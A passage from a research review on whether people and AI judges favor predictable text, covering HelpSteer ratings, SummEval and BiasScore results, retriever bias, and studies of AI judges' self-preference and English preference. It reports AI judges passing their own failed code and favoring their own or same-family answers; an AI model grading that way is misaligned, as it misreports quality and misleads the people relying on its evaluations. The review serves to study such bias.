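A single trait like this could alone produce a typicality bias rate above 50%. Suppose raters ignore predictability but pick the longer response 65% of the time, and the longer response is also the more predictable one in 65% of pairs. The more predictable response then wins 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 of the time, or 54.5%, which is close to the mean for TL;DR. To reach 60%, both figures would have to be about 72%. That is a strong relationship for one trait, but length, layout and clarity could each contribute part of the effect.

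In discussing future work, Zhang and colleagues mention that reward models can be biased toward length and style, and they cite methods for correcting this. However, their regressions do not include length or format.

The regressions can't distinguish between two explanations for why raters like lists. Raters may like lists partly because they are familiar, which would be a case of familiarity bias. But if raters like lists because they are easy to scan, they should like an unfamiliar layout that is equally easy to scan just as much, and a correction aimed at predictability would penalize a useful feature.

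Even correctness is only partly controlled for. Two responses may both get a 3 although one contains an error the annotator missed. If errors are more common in less predictable responses, paired responses still differ in actual correctness, and the estimate of $\alpha$ is too high. The illusory truth effect could instead make the estimate too low by inflating the correctness ratings of familiar claims. We don't know which bias is larger.

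HelpSteer's responses raise a further problem because a language model wrote them. When a model samples an odd token, the rest of its response can go off course. The response is then both less probable and worse, often more in coherence than in factual correctness.

Zhang and colleagues address doubts about quality mainly with the adjusted regression, which they take as confirmation that predictability matters "above and beyond correctness". The result supports that claim, but both regressions control only for correctness, so their agreement can't rule out clarity or length as explanations. Llama and GLM agree, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one reader model. But both models learned from very large collections of text, and if well-organized writing is more predictable to one, it is probably more predictable to the other.

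Zhang and colleagues also appeal to psychology. Besides mere exposure and fluency, they cite the availability heuristic, in which things that come to mind easily seem more likely. They also cite schema congruity theory, and infer from it that people accept information less critically when it fits their existing mental models. These ideas make some bias plausible even before looking at the data, but they can't be used to work out how much of the 0.57 is due to bias and how much to merit.

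A later paper, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cites the result as evidence that annotators favor responses that are likely under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. It adds that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect. The paper does not replicate the result, as its own finding is about supervised fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how well the HelpSteer estimate applies to jokes, poems and stories, where mode collapse is most noticeable. Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to break ties when many responses are equally good, which is common in creative writing. But two jokes with the same correctness rating need not be equally funny. Raters might favor familiar text more when they have no facts to check, or less because they expect a joke to surprise them.

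### Designs that could separate bias from quality

The easiest improvement would be to reanalyze HelpSteer. Besides correctness and helpfulness, its annotators rated coherence, complexity and verbosity, and anyone can count the tokens and list items in a response. Adding these variables to the regression would show how much of $\alpha$ they account for.

It would also be useful to fit the 28,283 pairs without the correctness term, which the published table does not do. If adding correctness lowers $\alpha$ from, say, 1.0 to 0.46, then quality explains much of the link between predictability and helpfulness, and better measures of quality would probably weaken the link further. If $\alpha$ barely changes, quality is less likely to explain the link.

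Adding control variables can also hide a real bias. If familiar wording makes a response seem more coherent than it is, controlling for rated coherence removes part of the effect under study. Counts of tokens and list items don't have this problem because they don't depend on anyone's impression. For correctness, researchers could replace the annotators' ratings with an answer key or with checks by experts with unlimited time.

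An experiment could avoid much of the difficulty by changing a text's predictability and as little else as possible. Researchers would write a second version of a response, with the same claims in the same order and the same layout and length, but with less common phrasing or word order in places. Annotators would then choose the version they prefer or call the two equal. If the true rate of preference for the more predictable version were 57%, the study would need about 400 choices, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. At 52%, it would need about 4,900.

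The weakness of this design is that rare wording is often harder to understand, so the edits could make the text worse as well as less familiar. A comprehension test would help. If readers answer questions about both versions equally well and equally fast, a remaining preference for the common phrasing is hard to attribute to clarity. However, familiarity is supposed to work by making text easier to process, and a strict test of reading speed could screen out that effect too.

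Researchers could also test whether familiarity itself changes ratings by keeping the texts the same and varying what annotators are used to reading. Zajonc did this by showing each invented word often to some people and rarely to others. In a version for preference data, one group of annotators would spend several days reading answers in one style, while another group read equally good answers in a different style. Both groups would then compare the same pairs, with one response in each style. Since both groups would judge identical texts, text quality could not explain a difference in their choices. However, a few days of reading is little compared with the lifetime of reading that a base model's probabilities are meant to represent.

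## How AI judges score predictable text

AI judges are easier to test for familiarity bias than people are, because researchers can give a judge texts that people have already graded. If the judge's scores follow predictability more closely than the human grades do, the difference may be bias. Three studies from 2024 made this comparison, one on news summaries, one on short factual sentences and grammar corrections, and one on chatbot answers. The judges they tested are now several generations old, but later studies still build on their results.

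### Grades for news summaries

Stureborg and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Experts had graded the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and GPT-4 graded the same four qualities. The dataset is older than GPT-4, so GPT-4 could not have been favoring its own writing. For each grade $g$, Stureborg and colleagues averaged the perplexity of the set $S_g$ of summaries that received it:

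$$\overline{\text{perplexity}}(g) = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{s \in S_g} \text{perplexity}(s)$$

GPT-4 gave no 1s for coherence or fluency, so the table compares grades 2 and 5.

| Quality graded | GPT-4, grade 2 to grade 5 | Drop | Experts, grade 2 to grade 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 to 5.34 | 2.81 | 6.80 to 6.36 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 7.53 to 5.51 | 2.02 | 7.14 to 6.26 | 0.88 |
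| Consistency | 7.61 to 6.06 | 1.55 | 7.42 to 6.43 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 7.45 to 6.01 | 1.44 | 7.71 to 6.39 | 1.32 |

The two drops are nearly the same on fluency, where some link to perplexity is legitimate. They differ most on coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together, and relevance, which depends on whether the summary picks the right content.

GPT-4 also tended to give higher grades to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. Articles whose summaries it gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those whose summaries it gave a 5. When experts graded the summaries, the two averages were 7.67 and 7.63. GPT-4 was asked to grade only the summaries, so it may have been responding to familiar subject matter. But predictable articles probably lead to predictable summaries, in which case the article's perplexity is a rougher measure of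 the summary's.

The average perplexity at each grade also depends on how graders use the scale. Suppose two graders rank 100 summaries identically, but one gives a 5 to the best 10 and the other to the best 50. If better summaries are at all more predictable, the 10 will have a lower average perplexity than the 50. Stureborg and colleagues report that people mostly gave 4s and 5s for consistency, while GPT-4 often gave low grades. Some of the difference between GPT-4 and the experts could therefore come from how they used the scale. The number of summaries at each grade would help to check this, but the table of averages doesn't include it.

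### BiasScore

Ohi and colleagues compared the judge with people on each text separately. They call their rank correlation BiasScore, and compute it with the judge's and human scores on the same mean and range:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(\text{output} \mid \text{input, task}),\ \text{score}_{\text{judge}} - \text{score}_{\text{human}}\big)$$

The study used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B as judges on two tasks that already had human ratings. In data-to-text, a system turns a database entry into an English sentence, and people had rated 2,846 of these sentences on five criteria. In grammar correction, people had rated 4,221 sentences corrected by a system on grammar and fluency.

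| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | relevance | .43 | .28 |
| | data coverage | .40 | .24 |
| | correctness | .36 | .21 |
| | text structure | .36 | .17 |
| | fluency | .26 | .20 |
| | all criteria together | .38 | .17 |
| Grammar correction | grammar | .46 | .24 |
| | fluency | .36 | .16 |
| | both criteria together | .43 | .21 |

Every score is positive, so both judges overrated probable text on every criterion. In data-to-text, both judges showed a larger bias on relevance than on fluency. Relevance here means that the sentence reports what is in the database entry, which it can do in common or uncommon wording. A judge with this bias therefore scores a sentence's content higher partly because the wording is familiar. A model trained on such relevance scores could raise them by using more familiar wording, without its output becoming more relevant.

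Ohi and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing criteria that concern only the output, such as fluency, from criteria that also depend on the input, such as relevance. Probability is a reasonable sign of fluency, so rewarding it does less harm when grading fluency. GPT-4's grades in SummEval roughly fit this account, but some of the BiasScores don't. GPT-3.5 was as biased on text structure as on correctness, and its highest BiasScore was for grammar, which concerns only the output. Llama-2-13B's BiasScores for relevance and fluency differed by only .08.

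GPT-3.5's bias scores are about twice Llama's, even though Ohi and colleagues measured both against Llama's probabilities. If each judge favored the text it found most predictable, Llama's probabilities should have explained Llama's ratings best. GPT-3.5 may simply be more biased. Alternatively, both judges may respond to conventional wording that any language model finds predictable, and Llama's ratings may contain more noise, which would weaken the correlation. Llama's ratings agreed less with people's on data-to-text (a correlation of .40, against .48 for GPT-3.5), though slightly more on grammar correction.

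BiasScore can also be positive for reasons other than familiarity. One is that two sets of scores can have the same range but different spreads. Suppose the judge's scores and the human scores both correlate at .4 with log-probability and at .5 with each other, but the judge's are twice as spread out. The ordinary correlation between log-probability and the difference in scores is then .23, although predictability influences the judge's ranking no more than the human ranking. Another is length. The log-probability is a total over the whole output, so it falls as the output gets longer, and a judge that scored long sentences too low would also get a positive BiasScore.

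An example from Ohi and colleagues shows how much a finding of likelihood bias depends on the human scores. One system turned an entry that places "MotorSport Vision" in Fawkham into "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham." People gave the sentence 85 out of 100, and the judge gave it 2.46 out of 5. It was among the least probable sentences in the test set (541st of 568), and Ohi and colleagues attribute the judge's low score to likelihood bias. But the sentence garbles a name, so a strict human editor might well agree with the judge.

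### Chatbot answers

The third study of 2024 compared how AI judges and people evaluate conversations. Its revised version, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers to their question and pick the better one. The researchers asked each AI judge to choose between the same two answers. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to limit the effect of order.

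For each pair, they subtracted one answer's perplexity from the other's, using the judge's own probabilities given the prompt. They sorted the pairs into bins $b$ by this difference and computed a win rate for answer A in each bin:

$$W(b) = \frac{\text{pairs in } b \text{ in which the rater picked A}}{\text{all pairs in } b}$$

They did the same with the human votes. A steeper curve for the judge means that it favors predictability more than the users did.

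Four of the six judges had clearly steeper curves than the users: Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and OASST-Pythia-12B, all small open models. StableLM-7B did not show the pattern at all. The paper's main text includes Dolly-12B among the judges that favored predictable answers, but the chart's caption lists it as an exception. These were weak judges, but weakness alone is a poor explanation for a steep curve, because a judge that often chose at random would have a flatter curve than the users.

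Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At a given perplexity difference, every judge except Dolly and StableLM favored its own answer about as much as it favored another model's. Every judge's own answers were also more predictable to it, on average, than other models' answers. They concluded that self-preference may just be a preference for predictable text. Other researchers have since tested this explanation.

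The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models tested. When users preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when users preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. To include stronger judges in the perplexity analysis, the researchers added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Perplexity affected all of these models' judgments more than it affected the users'. But the Arena data contained no human votes on the Llama models' answers, so the researchers could not compare how these models judged their own answers with how they judged others'.

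### Proposed causes

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from how developers train language models. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity on an enormous body of text, and later training lowers it on example dialogues. Text that still has high perplexity after training is probably unlike most of what the model learned from. It may come from a field where the judge is weak, and the judge could then fail to detect its merits and give it a low score.

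GPT-4 knew more than the other judges but favored its own answers most, whereas this explanation implies that judges should become less biased as they learn more. Wataoka and colleagues found that individual cases often involved style rather than factual errors. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. Users preferred the direct answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may choose between answers of similar quality by how well they match its own policies, such as stating a caveat first. An answer that follows the judge's policies is probably also predictable to the judge, so a correlation with perplexity would not show whether the judge favors the answer for its predictability or for following those policies.

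Training a model to predict text does not necessarily make it prefer predictable text, because an AI judge can assign a sentence a low probability and still rate it excellent. The two may be linked because the judge's verdict is itself a prediction. In training data, praise presumably follows polished text more often than awkward text, so a judge might reproduce that association even when it is told to grade something else, such as relevance.

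### Search results

Retrieval models, which rank documents by their relevance to a query, seem to have a similar preference. Many of them start as language models trained to fill in hidden words, which developers then train further to score relevance. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied why such models rank AI-written documents above human-written ones with similar content. They had Llama-2-7B rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and a retriever named ANCE scored that text higher. The correlation was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

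This experiment comes closer than the studies of judges do to changing only a text's predictability. Human annotators found smaller quality differences among the rewrites than between the rewrites and the originals. However, the correlations are between average perplexity and average score at each temperature. Averaging removes most of the variation between documents, so perplexity could explain much less of a single document's score.

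Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression on human-written documents and AI rewrites of them. They first predicted a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, then used the predicted perplexity to explain its relevance score. With only two kinds of source, the standard form of this method reduces to a ratio:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{average score of AI texts} - \text{average score of human texts}}{\text{average perplexity of AI texts} - \text{average perplexity of human texts}}$$

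A negative value means that lower perplexity goes with a higher score. Across six retrievers and three datasets, the value was significantly negative in 10 of 18 cases. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific articles, it was significant for only one retriever.

Using the ratio assumes that perplexity causes the whole difference in scores. If the rewriting model also made documents clearer or used words closer to those in typical queries, the estimated effect of perplexity would include the effects of those changes. The method can correct for differences in meaning between documents only if rewriting affects relevance scores through perplexity alone, which is hard to guarantee.

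Wang and colleagues go further than the studies of judges in explaining the preference mathematically. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ be the loss for filling in hidden words, which is low for predictable documents, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ the loss for retrieval, which is low for documents with high relevance scores. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradients of the two with respect to the document's internal representation $d$ are related by

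$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial d}$$

where every entry of $K$ is positive and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A small change that makes each part of a document easier to predict then also raises its relevance score. The proof requires, among other things, that the averaged representations of a query and a relevant document point in exactly the same direction, and that retrieval training doesn't disturb what the model learned about filling in words. It also replaces a standard nonlinear step with a linear one.

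The theorem covers models that score a document by comparing its representation with a query's. An AI judge is a chatbot that writes a verdict, so the theorem doesn't explain its behavior. It does support the idea that a preference learned while predicting text can carry over to a later task. Wang and colleagues believe that retrievers already had this preference when people wrote nearly everything on the web. It had little visible effect until AI-written documents, which have lower perplexity, entered the same rankings.

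### Choosing between human and AI descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested models as shopping and research assistants. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, write their own versions. The same models were then given one human and one AI description of the same item and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen human research assistants, six of them for each type of item, made similar choices without knowing which descriptions were written by AI.

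| Item | AI text by | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People and models differed most on products, where people usually chose the human text and models usually chose the AI text. The human baseline is small, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a commentary on the work, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that experts typically write the kinds of product descriptions and abstracts used in the study. The human texts were therefore probably not unusually poor, although some AI versions may still have been better.

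Laurito and colleagues' results fit a familiarity bias, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable. But they did not measure perplexity, and models might also favor AI text for other features, such as its tone or the order in which it lists a product's advantages.

The models mostly shared a preference for AI writing, whichever model had produced it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to test whether each model chose its own descriptions more often than the other models did. The analysis adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models and how often each model chose AI text in general. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), while models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The shared preference may arise because the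 same phrasing is predictable to models that learned from similar text.

The order of the descriptions also had a large effect. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check it, models picked the same position in both orders, whichever text was there, for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Such choices pull the measured preference for AI text toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item 80% of the time and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. It would choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall. Models that often choose by position may therefore prefer AI text more than their results suggest.

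### Measurements on newer judges

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, each in a different language. They correlated the strength of a judge's preference with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so the perplexity difference accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The model's preferences also differed by language when the perplexity difference was the same.

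Some of this correlation may be legitimate. A judge that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will assign "Paris" a high probability after the question and will also choose it because it is correct. The perplexity of a factual answer therefore partly measures how well it matches what the judge has learned, and a judge should choose the answer that matches best. This is less of a problem for jokes or product descriptions. Perplexities are also hard to compare across languages, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others, which changes the average surprise per token.

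Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied judges from four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from all four families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. The answers from a judge's own family came from another model in that family, never from the judge itself. For each answer, the researchers recorded the judge's average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

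Judges also favored answers from their own model family. To separate this bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. The same-family judge was more favorable in all four cases, by 3.4 points for Llama and 7.6 to 8.4 points for the others, with an average of 6.7. Comparing how one judge treats different families would have been simpler but misleading. By that method, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

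The researchers then added the difference in log-probability to a regression that already included measures of quality, length and similarity of style. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. Much of the family preference therefore overlaps with predictability. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since answers from the same family may share other features that a judge favors.

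In the same regression, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.144, an odds ratio of about 1.15. Zhang and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for human ratings in HelpSteer. This difference does not show that AI judges are less biased than people, because the HelpSteer regression did not adjust for length or style, and 55.4% of the AI judges' verdicts reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Awuni and colleagues counted those reversals as ties, which weakens any real preference in the data.

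The model families in this study date from 2024. Their weights are public, so anyone can compute the probabilities they assign to a text. Researchers often can't do this for the leading commercial models, so the evidence about predictability comes mostly from judges weaker than the best available.

### What this could do to benchmark rankings

Many benchmarks rank chatbots by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline's. Suppose two equally good chatbots would each win 50% of the time with an unbiased judge. If one chatbot's answers are one standard deviation more predictable to the judge than the baseline's, the coefficient of 0.144 implies that it would win about 53.6% of the time. The other would stay at 50% if its answers were as predictable as the baseline's.

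A difference of 3.6 points is enough to change the order of a leaderboard where scores are close. In the snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0 that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbors in the top ten was 1.09 points, and the average same-family advantage of 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps. This comparison covers only the size of the effects. Awuni and colleagues didn't rerank AlpacaEval with different judges, and a chatbot gains a place only if it benefits more than its neighbors do.

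In their own data, replacing a panel balanced across the four families with other combinations of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. These changes reflect every difference between the judges, including skill and sensitivity to order, so familiarity accounts for only part of them.

Showing answers in both orders cancels a simple preference for the first position, but not a familiarity bias, because a predictable answer is equally predictable in either position. A panel of judges from different model families can balance the preferences of individual families, but not a preference that all the judges share, such as the one for AI-written descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiments. A benchmark whose judges all have that preference would favor chatbots that write in that style.

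## Whether predictability itself explains what judges prefer

Wataoka and colleagues suggested that self-preference may be only a preference for predictable text, because a judge's own answers are usually more predictable to it than other models' answers. If so, correcting for predictability would remove both biases, but some self-preference would remain if it also has other causes.

### GPT-4's preference for its own answers

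Wataoka and colleagues took their measure of self-preference from research on fairness, where one standard requires a classifier to recognize deserving cases equally often in every group. They compared how often a judge agrees with users who preferred its answer and how often it agrees with users who preferred the other model's:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{users preferred own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{users preferred other})$$

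GPT-4's agreement rates, given earlier, are .945 when users preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960 comparisons) and .425 when they preferred the other one (118 of 278). Its bias is the difference, .520.

The bias looks much smaller if the same counts are used to compare how often GPT-4 and users picked GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 picked it in 2,012 of the 2,238 comparisons, or 90%, and users picked it in 88%. The difference in agreement rates is large mainly because GPT-4 often disagreed with users in the few cases where they preferred the other answer, and some of those user votes may have been mistakes.

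Mistaken votes can make an unbiased judge look biased. In an invented example, GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95 of 100 comparisons, and users vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. On average, they cast 86 votes for GPT-4, nearly all of them correct, and 14 against it, of which 9.5 are mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it. Its bias score would be .67, higher than GPT-4's.

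Mistaken votes lower a weak model's score, because many of the votes for its answers are mistakes. This may be why three of the small open models, OASST-Pythia-12B, Dolly-12B and StableLM-7B, scored below zero. The familiarity explanation doesn't easily account for OASST's score. As a judge, OASST responded to perplexity more strongly than users did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers were, so it should have favored its own. Mistaken votes could have hidden that preference, but the data don't show that they did.

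The explanation also remains untested on GPT-4, whose perplexities were unavailable. To test it properly, researchers need a better standard of quality than single votes. Some studies use tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models that weren't being compared vote on the better answer, and used the majority vote as the gold label. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) adjusted for quality using scores from third-party judges. These methods can separate self-preference from merit, but they can't detect a preference for predictable text if the outside judges share it.

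### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to spot a wrong solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this weakness has inflated estimates of self-preference. Many studies count how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong or inferior, which limits them to questions the judge did badly on, where its verdicts are likely to be least reliable. A judge that chose at random on these questions would vote for its own wrong answer half the time.

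To remove this effect, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. They kept the question and the opposing answer the same and asked the judge to vote again. Their measure of self-preference is the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant that other AI models had judged the answer to be the worse of the two. Some of the results were:

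| Judge | Task | Votes for own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 52.8% | +10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for another model's wrong answers almost exactly as often as for its own. GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own. Across all tests, the control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average.

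That average can mislead because it includes reductions of more than 100%. If one judge's score falls from 50 points to −20 and another's falls from 50 to 30, the reductions are 140% and 40%, which average 90% even though the second judge still favors itself strongly. According to the abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant after the control. This conflicts with a summary of the paper for general readers, which describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without true self-preference.

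The remaining bias tends to be larger in larger models. For the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, the difference rose from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points, the last for the 72-billion-parameter model. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so their figures come from fewer examples, with 50 for the largest model compared with 173 for the smallest. But the increase is steady, which suggests results from small judges may understate the self-preference of large ones.

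This experiment is also indirect evidence about familiarity. If judges' own wrong answers are more predictable to them than other models' wrong answers, a strong preference for predictable text should make them vote for their own more often. Many judges did not do so, which suggests that familiarity may have little influence on some tasks, particularly in mathematics, where 9 of 11 judges showed no significant preference for their own answers. However, the study did not measure perplexity, and two models that make the same mistake may write equally predictable answers.

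### Self-preference on pass-or-fail criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the perplexity explanation more directly. In rubric-based grading, a judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of several criteria. Two of their three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval gives instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench runs tests on code. HealthBench grades medical advice, which a program can't check in the same way, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five AI judges as the standard.

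For each judge, they counted how often it passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. They then compared this error rate on the judge's own answers with its average error rate on answers from unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of own failures the judge marks as passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures it marks as passes}}$$

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's own code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these, or 38%, as passes. It made the same error on 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was 20. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

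Some of that difference comes from difficulty, since GPT-5 mostly fails on hard problems, where its errors are harder to see. But the ratio stayed between 5 and 12 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only the tests that both models in each comparison had failed. So the ability confound that Roytburg and colleagues described can't easily explain all of GPT-5's self-preference.

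GPT-5 might still overrate its own code because it misunderstands a problem the same way as writer and judge. If it misreads the problem when writing, its code solves the wrong problem, and if it repeats the mistake when judging, that code will look correct. Another model's code may fail the same test for a reason GPT-5 can see. GPT-5 could therefore favor its own code without recognizing it or being influenced by how predictable it is.

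GPT-5's probabilities were also unavailable, so the perplexity analysis covers nine judges with public weights. For each judge, the researchers sorted all the answers by perplexity, divided them into quarters, and calculated the ratio within each quarter. If self-preference were only a preference for predictable text, the ratio should be about 1 among answers of similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then calculated separate ratios for the answers it identified as its own and the rest.

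| Benchmark | Simple average of the nine judges' ratios | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter (95% interval) | Own answers the judge recognized | Own answers it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The first column of ratios is only a rough guide, because the other columns combine the judges differently. One judge, GPT-oss-120B, also has a ratio of 5.97 on LiveCodeBench, which raises the average there.

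The best evidence against the familiarity explanation comes from LiveCodeBench, where judges still passed their own failed answers about one and a half times as often as other models' failed answers. On HealthBench, the ratio of 1.03 is statistically significant but tiny, and these nine judges had little self-preference to explain. The IFEval result fits the familiarity explanation, because there is no sign of self-preference among the most predictable answers.

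The lowest quarter also covers a wide range of predictability. The judges' own answers are probably among the most predictable in it, so familiarity could still explain part of the 1.48 ratio. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference follows self-recognition more closely than perplexity. Panickssery and colleagues had reported a link between self-preference and self-recognition in 2024. On LiveCodeBench, judges overrated the answers they recognized and were stricter than usual with those they did not. A judge might recognize its own writing because the text is easy for it to predict, in which case recognition partly measures familiarity. Length may also play a part, and the recognition analysis did not control for it. Across all twelve judges in the study, the LiveCodeBench ratio rose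 from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling a judge, truthfully or falsely, that it wrote an answer, while keeping the text and its predictability almost the same. A higher score after a false label would show that believed authorship matters. If the score stayed the same, the judge would not be responding to the label, though it could still be responding to features it shares with the writer.

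### Preference for English answers

Judges that compare answers in two languages often favor the English one. Zhou and colleagues asked whether this is simply because English is more predictable to models, which have learned from more English than any other language. As described earlier, preference and perplexity correlated at only about −.3 to −.4.

The researchers measured the predictability of an answer rather than of its phrasing. A judge that normally begins with "The answer is" might assign high perplexity to a bare answer, whatever its content. To avoid this, the researchers had the judge answer each question in its own words and used GPT-4.1 to insert each candidate answer into the judge's usual phrasing. They then computed perplexity only over the answer's words.

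For a given difference in perplexity, the judge M-Prometheus-14B favored an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. It showed this preference despite instructions to disregard language. Adding the answers' languages to a regression of preference on perplexity improved its predictions only a little for Chinese but much more for Yoruba and other languages with little text online.

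Errors in the perplexity measure could account for part of this. If half the variation in measured perplexity were random error, a simple regression would estimate about half the true effect of perplexity. Some of the rest could then appear as an effect of language, because language and true perplexity are related. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's rewriting may have introduced such errors. The same concern applies whenever researchers match texts on an imperfect measure of familiarity, as with the quarters in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

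A judge may also favor English because it is more capable in English. When both answers were in the same language, some judges' accuracy was close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili. If a judge can check an English answer but not a Yoruba one, it has some reason to choose an English answer that looks right. This resembles the ability confound in self-preference and need not involve a preference for predictable wording.

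The preference also depended on the language of the question. Most judges leaned toward English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, M-Prometheus-14B usually leaned toward answers in that language. Its developers had trained it only on comparisons within one language, so it may have learned to expect the answer to be in the same language as the question. That expectation could be separate from how predictable the individual words are.

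### Following two models through training

The studies so far examined fully trained judges, so they can't show when a judge acquired its preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, compared models at successive stages of post-training to find out whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes it favor predictable writing as a judge. If so, a developer who used such a model to grade more original stories would see no improvement in the scores.

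They chose two families of 7-billion-parameter models with public versions from each stage of training. OLMo-2 has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO, and a final version that also had reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral-7B and has a fine-tuned version and a final DPO version. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Eleven of the 1,400 attempts were empty, leaving 1,389 stories.

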